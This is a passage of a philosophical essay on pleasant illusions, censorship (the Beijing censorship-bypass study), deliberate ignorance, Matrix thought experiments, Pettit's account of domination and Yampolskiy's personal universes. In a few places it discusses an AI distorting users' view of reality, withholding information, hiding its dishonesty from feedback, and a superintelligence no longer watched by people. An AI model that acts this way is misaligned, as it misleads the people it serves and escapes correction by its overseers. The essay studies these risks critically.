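Smith doubted that surveys could settle the matter, because people filling in a form can't put themselves in the state of mind of someone facing such a decision. The Chinese students who showed little interest in foreign news faced a real choice, though a much smaller one. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) studied 1,800 university students in Beijing and randomly chose some to receive 18 months of free access to a tool that bypassed the government's blocks on foreign websites. The rest continued to use the censored internet.

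Nearly half of the students with the tool never used it, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked foreign news sites. The tool was free, so cost can't explain this. Fear of punishment probably can't either, given what happened with another group.

These students got the same tool, along with small rewards for visiting Western news sites over four months. They read more foreign news and came to trust these sites more, and they kept reading after the rewards stopped. When the free access ran out, about 23% of the students who had been new to the uncensored internet paid to keep it. Chen and Yang conclude that the students had underestimated what uncensored news was worth and had to read some to find out.

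Reading it made them more pessimistic about China's economy and more sceptical of its government. According to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, they were 42% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong and 64% more likely to consider studying abroad. They wanted to leave the country but were no more likely to plan to protest.

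Most of the students had never thought that the truth was worth an evening's reading, which is different from clinging to a pleasant illusion. This helps a censor, who doesn't need to make the official story attractive if people don't look for another. But censorship that relies on this lack of interest is vulnerable. Knowledge spread slowly between students, and when one of them learned of a censored event, her roommate was about 13 percentage points more likely to know about it too. Using these figures, Chen and Yang estimate that the censorship would survive if many more students got free access, but that if all of them also got the encouragement, the whole student population would become informed.

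Rulers can provide that encouragement by accident. When China suddenly blocked Instagram in September 2014, many users got tools to reach it again. They then began using those tools to visit other blocked sites for the first time, and came across news there. A ruler who relies on people's lack of interest in politics therefore takes a risk by interrupting their entertainment. The mayor of Weissenberg seems to have understood this when he pleaded for his town's satellite dish.

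"We need to tell people where to look," Yang said in an American Economic Association article. If people relied on an AI like Harari's "oracle", it could withhold that information.

### Preferring not to know

Some people actively refuse information, even when it is free and they care about the answer. The psychologists Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero call this "deliberate ignorance" in *Cassandra's Regret*. Most of the Beijing students don't fit the definition, because they had too little interest in the information to be avoiding it.

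"Cassandra's Regret", a 2017 paper, reports surveys that asked representative samples of adults in Germany and Spain whether they would want to know about ten future events in advance. Between 85% and 90% would not want to know about unpleasant events, such as divorce or the date and cause of their own death, and 40% to 70% would not want to know about pleasant ones, such as the contents of a Christmas present. Only 1% wanted to know in every case.

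They explain this by regret. On their theory, people look for the worst regret that each choice could bring, and take the choice whose worst regret is smaller. Imagine that a woman could learn whether her marriage will last. Good news would add 2 to her happiness and bad news would subtract 10. If she asks, she might regret it by 10. If she doesn't, she misses at most 2 points of reassurance, so she doesn't ask. The chance of a divorce makes no difference under this rule, however small it is. Now suppose that an early warning would let her save the marriage, and that this is worth 15 to her. Even bad news would leave her 5 better off, so she has nothing to lose by asking. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

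Real decisions about medical tests fit this reasoning. Earlier studies of people at high risk of particular diseases found that only 10% to 30% refused to learn more, according to the British Psychological Society's *Heads in the sand*. In Malawi, about 20% of adults at risk of HIV chose not to learn their test results, even when researchers offered them money. These rates are far lower than the 85% to 90% in the surveys. One reason may be that patients can often act on a test result, while people who learn the date of their death can't change it. Another may be that survey respondents give up nothing by saying they would rather not know.

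Most of these questions concern the future, while someone in an illusion is wrong about the present. A later study by Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero (2024) is closer to that situation because it asked men about DNA paternity tests. Only 38% of German men without children, and 33% of Spanish ones, said they would have such a test if they became fathers, and most of those would do it without telling their partners. The study shows that many men would leave a belief central to their lives unchecked even when a cheap test could settle it. It doesn't show that they would all rather live with a falsehood, since some presumably had no doubts to settle.

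Whether people would want to find out that they were living in an illusion may therefore depend on whether they could leave. The truth would be useful to people who could, like the early warning about the marriage. Many may prefer not to hear it if they have no way out, because it could only hurt them. A ruler would gain by convincing people, even those who had begun to suspect the illusion, that nothing could be done about it.

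### Staying is easier than entering

A ruler only needs people to stay in an illusion, not to choose it. Most people say they would not enter Nozick's machine, but someone already inside one stays there unless they decide to leave. The machines in *The Matrix* connect people before they can refuse, and a government that controls the news gets most of its audience by default. For rulers like these, the half who chose to stay in a machine rather than leave for a life in Monaco matter more than the 84% of students who rejected Nozick's machine.

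Partial control of perception weakens the condition further. People whose picture of the world comes from one AI never face a single moment when they have to accept or reject it. To reject it, they would have to notice a reason to look elsewhere and then keep looking. They may see no reason to if they enjoy what the AI tells them. Users already tend to rate conversations more highly when Claude may be distorting their view of reality.

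A ruler would also influence what people think is outside the illusion. The students in De Brigard's study all started from the same illusion, but either 50% or 87% chose to stay, depending on how the alternative was described. They had to take that description on trust. Someone who controls the news could tell people that only a prison awaited them outside, even if they were free to leave for Monaco.

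All this supports premise 5, but "many people" may be too few. If 87% of a city of a million stayed, 130,000 would still leave, even when the alternative was prison. A ruler who needed people's work would lose theirs, and any who came back could tell the others what they had seen. If they went quietly, as the Beijing students hoped to, a ruler might be glad to be rid of them. If they resisted, the ruler would have to stop them by force, as the machines try to do with the rebels of Zion.

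None of the survey questions mentioned that somebody was using the illusion to control the people in it, so the answers don't show how people would react to a ruler's illusion. De Brigard's students had to imagine only that their lives were simulated, and Nozick's readers could assume that the operators meant well. People who discovered a ruler's illusion would also discover the ruler, and some would be angry enough to want to leave even if leaving made their lives worse. Propaganda similarly angered the young Hungarians whom it drove into politics. By contrast, the readers in the bookshop experiment hardly changed their choices when they learned that their chatbot had promoted sponsored books, but they had only a dollar at stake.

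## What would be wrong with an illusion people enjoy

People who discovered that a ruler had trapped them in a pleasant illusion might well be furious. But if they never found out, enjoyed their lives and died content, a hedonist would say that they had lost nothing. Anyone who disagrees has to explain what the harm is if nobody feels it.

In *What's So Bad About Living in the Matrix*, Pryor asks what the machines' captives lack that people care about besides their own experiences. He concludes that the worst thing about life in the Matrix is political.

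### Ten dollars to be mocked in secret

Hedonism gets some of its appeal from the idea that everyone is really after pleasant experiences. Pryor thinks this confuses what people aim at with how they feel when they get it. Suppose a man with a strange itch gives a girl a spoon because he has heard that doing so might make the itch go away. Another man gives her a spoon because he wants her to have one, and is pleased when she does. The first man wanted relief and had to guess how to get it. The second could predict that he would be pleased, because he already wanted the girl to have a spoon and people usually enjoy getting what they want.

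Pryor tests this with an imaginary offer to his students. He will put $10 into a student's bank account, and in return he and the student's friends will secretly make fun of the student. They have already done this to someone else, reading her journal aloud and doing impersonations. Pryor will then hypnotize the student to forget the deal, so the money will look like a bank error. At least 95% of his students turn him down.

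The result is less decisive than it looks. Ten dollars is very little, and refusing leaves things as they are, so some students may simply prefer the status quo, as De Brigard suspected of people who refuse the experience machine. A hedonist can add that the students find the thought of being mocked unpleasant while they are choosing, and that they are wrong to let it decide the matter. For anyone still tempted by the money, Pryor changes the secret to a lover's infidelity or a mother's torture. A hedonist can explain the second case by saying that the mother's pain is bad in itself. The infidelity is a stronger objection to hedonism, if the affair makes nobody unhappy and still seems a misfortune for the person deceived.

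Pryor asks what people value rather than what they should value. His test supports the claim that most people care how others really treat them, but it doesn't prove that they are right to. He also accepts that entering the machine could still be reasonable if the real world were nasty enough.

### What the captives don't have

The captives may have some of what they seem to be missing. Pryor allows that a lifelong captive may really have eaten steak, in the captive's own sense of the words, much as Chalmers thinks Neo really has hair. Pryor therefore looks for something that captives lack even though they value it and mean the same thing by it as everyone else.

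One possible problem with an enjoyable illusion is that it keeps people from scientific knowledge. Physicists in the Matrix are probably wrong about what their world is made of and what its laws are. Pryor thinks this would matter a great deal to some people, but that most non-physicists would not start a rebellion over it.

Friendship matters to far more people. Pryor asks his readers to imagine waking tomorrow in a new colony with no memory of their past. Today they can spend their savings on improving their new life, for instance by paying $1,000 for a flat without cockroaches. They can also choose between real friends and perfect imitations with no inner life. Most people Pryor knows would choose the real friends, even if that meant living with more cockroaches. This objection applies to solitary machines like Nozick's but not to the Matrix, where most of the people Neo meets are real.

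The machines also limit the captives' control over the future. A captive can open a restaurant or become a famous actor. But Pryor supposes that if the machines want to keep the simulation at the end of the twentieth century, they must at some point erase everyone's memories and start again from, say, 1980, which would undo any lasting social change. They would presumably also sabotage anyone trying to build an AI. The captives are slaves, even if they are contented. They mean the same thing by "political freedom" as people outside do, so they are wrong to think they have it.

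The film never mentions such a reset, but Pryor's argument doesn't depend on one, since it is bad enough that the machines could reset the world whenever they liked. A harder problem is that most people outside simulations have little control over the distant future either. A medieval farmer, for example, could do almost nothing about what his village would be like in 200 years. Pryor answers that people can accept limits set by nature, such as being unable to holiday in the centre of the sun, but don't want other intelligent beings deciding their future for them. He therefore objects more to the machines having control over the captives' future than to the captives having so little.

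### A Matrix built by rescuers

Vasiliou (2005), in *Reality, what matters, and The Matrix*, tests how much of the horror comes from the machines by replacing them with human scientists. In his story, first published on the official Matrix website (2002), exhaust from large cars has destroyed the ozone layer and made the Earth uninhabitable for 100,000 years. The scientists build a solar-powered machine that keeps people alive in vats, gives them a shared simulated world, and wakes them when the planet has recovered.

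Vasiliou thinks that people would be better off in this simulation than struggling to survive outside. Two people who fell in love there would really know each other, even though their physical hands never touched. A novelist whose book had 10,000 readers there would really have 10,000 readers. No one would have to deceive them, either. Children could learn at school that their bodies are floating in vats, and put on goggles to see the world outside. They might find this about as exciting as learning that a solid table consists of tiny moving parts. Vasiliou asks whether a Morpheus in this world should free everybody if the Earth still needed another 10,000 years to recover.

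He probably shouldn't. Pryor similarly writes that if the Matrix involved real people and no slavery, "maybe it wouldn't be so bad after all". Vasiliou concludes that people want to control their reality themselves.

His story leaves out who controls the machine in the meantime. The machine sustains itself, so perhaps nobody does, and its inhabitants are subject to it as people are subject to the climate. But if a committee of scientists stayed outside with the power to rewrite the simulated world, the inhabitants would depend on that committee for everything, however kind its intentions. The same would be true if the machine were an AI that could change its plans.

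Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his work on AI, and his son Stephen object less to the false beliefs than to the limits that the Matrix puts on creativity, according to the official Matrix website's *Philosophy and The Matrix* (2002). They follow the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who thought human beings are distinctive because they can redefine what they are and so open up new worlds. The first monks and the first trade unionists, for example, gave people a new kind of person to be. The Dreyfuses think people can't do this in a world that somebody has programmed in advance.

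That is true of a video game with a fixed list of options, but a simulation that followed the laws of physics whatever people did in it could offer as many possibilities as physics allows. If the captives in the film can't found a new way of life, it is probably because the machines would stop them, which is Pryor's complaint again. The Dreyfuses' worry applies more strongly to an illusion designed to please. People who always got what they already wanted would have little reason to want anything new, and this could happen even if no ruler intended it.

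### The kindly master

The political philosopher Philip Pettit gives a more exact account of living under someone else's control. He traces it to ancient Rome, where, he told the magazine Persuasion, being free meant having no boss. The Romans illustrated this with a slave who had a kind master.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that someone interferes in a person's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Misrepresentation includes deceiving people and manipulating what they perceive. Domination requires only that someone could interfere more or less at will. If an employer could fire a worker for her political opinions but lets her speak at election time, she speaks by his permission. Domination is most clearly objectionable when it affects the choices people need to live well in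 their society, such as whom to associate with and where to live.

The alternative view is that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* points out two odd results of this view. The slaves of a well-meaning master would be freer than those of a cruel master, even though both masters have the same rights over their slaves. A slave would also become freer as he got better at reading his master's moods and pleasing him. He would be safer, but it seems wrong to call this freedom.

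Pettit adds that people can be dominated without knowing it, although whoever dominates them must know. This describes the captives in *The Matrix*. The rival idea of subordination, which the philosopher Niko Kolodny regards as the more serious wrong, fits them much less well. As Pettit reads Kolodny, one person is subordinate to another only if the other's greater power somehow registers between them, and only individual human beings can stand in this relation. On that reading, machines that nobody has heard of cannot subordinate anyone. Kolodny allows that being subject to an "alien power" may also be objectionable. He treats this as the lesser complaint, but it seems to be the main one for people ruled through a hidden illusion.

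Critics of Pettit's view object that domination matters only because it makes interference likely. Suppose a master's character is so steady that the chance he will ever mistreat his slaves is one in a million, while citizens of a decent republic run a greater risk of meeting a corrupt policeman. If people want security, the slaves have more of it. Pettit replies that the aim should be to reduce the master's power over the slaves, whereas the critics would be satisfied with improving his character.

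With human masters the dispute makes little practical difference, because characters change and masters die and leave their slaves to someone else. It would matter more with an AI that never died and had a provably good character. Pettit would have to call its subjects unfree although they had nothing to fear, and many people would find it hard to care about that kind of unfreedom. But nobody can prove an AI's good character yet. Friedl and colleagues have shown that feedback on an AI's behaviour can't guarantee even that the AI is honest. Until someone can establish an AI's character, people who want only security have the same reason as Pettit to limit its power.

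### Does consent make a difference?

Nobody in the film's pods agreed to be there. The captives' consent could have made the machines' power acceptable, depending on what they agreed to and whether they could change their minds.

Someone who enters a simulation knowingly and can walk out is in the best position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example from Pettit in which Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return them without 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her, but only on her instructions, so he is not her master. An operator who makes a woman wait a day before leaving, because she asked him to, is in Bob's position. An operator who could keep her longer dominates her, even if he has let everyone else go. She also needs a life outside to return to. If she has sold her house to pay for the machine, and her friends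 have all entered their own, she is nearly as dependent on the operator as if he had locked the door.

Now suppose she asks the operator to erase her memory of entering, as Cypher wanted. He deceives her only in a way she requested, but he may still wrong her, because she loses her control over him along with the memory. Andrea can ask Bob for her keys because she knows he has them, but this woman can't ask to leave a place she doesn't know she is in. His power over her is arbitrary on both main accounts of what keeps power from being so. One requires effective rules that everybody concerned knows, and she has forgotten them. The other requires that the people affected control the power, and she no longer can. Her consent explains how the operator came to dominate her, but it doesn't limit what he can do now, just as a contract doesn't keep a man free after he has sold himself into slavery.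 She could protect herself by first telling a trusted friend to have her woken every two years and ask whether she wants to go back. The operator would then have to answer to the friend, provided the friend could make him open the pod.

Lack of consent can't be the whole complaint about being born into an illusion, because nobody agrees to the country or century they are born in. Young children also live under their parents' power, and some critics argue from this that freedom from such power is not always good. But parents' power normally shrinks as their children grow up, and courts and relatives can limit it in the meantime. Vasiliou's schoolchildren could grow up to demand a say in how the machine works, if there were anybody to ask. The captives in the film remain like infants all their lives, under a power they have never heard of. The machines dominate them even if Chalmers is right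 that most of their everyday beliefs are true.

Tricking someone into entering a simulation is wrong whatever happens next. If a clinic tells a man that he is having a brain scan and connects him to a simulation, it has misrepresented his options. Under Pettit's definition, this is actual interference, not just the power to interfere. The man's consent doesn't count, because he consented to a scan. But if he soon discovers the truth and can leave whenever he likes, the clinic no longer dominates him, although it has lied to him. The woman who had her memory erased was never lied to against her will, yet she may spend the rest of her life in the operator's power. Whether people have been deceived is therefore a poor test of whether somebody rules them.

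### A universe for each person

Some people propose simulated worlds as a benefit. In *Personal Universes*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) suggests them as a solution to a problem in AI safety. A superintelligent AI is supposed to act on human values, but people's values conflict, and combining them probably means sacrificing somebody's interests. Yampolskiy would avoid combining them by giving each person a simulated universe that keeps adjusting to its owner's values. He assumes that an AI can learn what each person wants.

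The owner could be a king or a slave in their universe and make it as dangerous as they liked, with an "undo button" for regrets. Robots would look after the bodies of those who still had them, while others might live as software. People could visit one another's universes, or share one for as long as they agreed on its values. Yampolskiy thinks it would probably be best if users "forgot" they were in a simulation, so that their surroundings did not come to feel unreal. The other inhabitants might be programs without minds.

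He argues that this would be better for everyone except those who want other people's values to be served less well. That overlooks people who want something from one another. Suppose a man wants a particular woman to love him, and she doesn't. He wishes her no harm, but no pair of universes can give both of them what they want. The AI could give him an imitation of her and make him forget that it is one, but their wishes would still conflict without his knowing it. If he is like the people who chose real friends over a flat without cockroaches, he would have refused the imitation.

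The proposal also needs a superintelligence to run the physical world and share out its resources. Yampolskiy lists this among his concerns and leaves the security of the system to future work. He expects the physical world to be easier to secure once most people and their complicated preferences are "out of the way". Their absence may make sabotage less likely, but it also means they can't keep watch on the superintelligence. Even someone with complete power over a personal universe would still be under the superintelligence's control, and would have forgotten this.

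This would avoid being domination only if those running the universes couldn't alter one or close its exit against its owner's wishes, even if they wanted to. Someone independent of them would have to be able to inspect their work and stop them. They should also gain nothing by keeping people inside, since an operator who charged by the month would have a reason to make leaving difficult. These conditions would be hard enough for a company to meet, and it is not clear who could stop a superintelligence.

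Yampolskiy could answer that an AI perfectly aligned with its user is her servant, because its power follows her wishes as Bob's follows Andrea's. This is a good answer if she can give the AI new instructions and nobody else can retrain it. But it doesn't work if she has forgotten that the AI exists, because she can no longer tell it to stop. Yampolskiy could remove the forgetting from his proposal and keep most of the rest. Knowing that their world was simulated would then trouble some users, but they could at least decide whether to stay.
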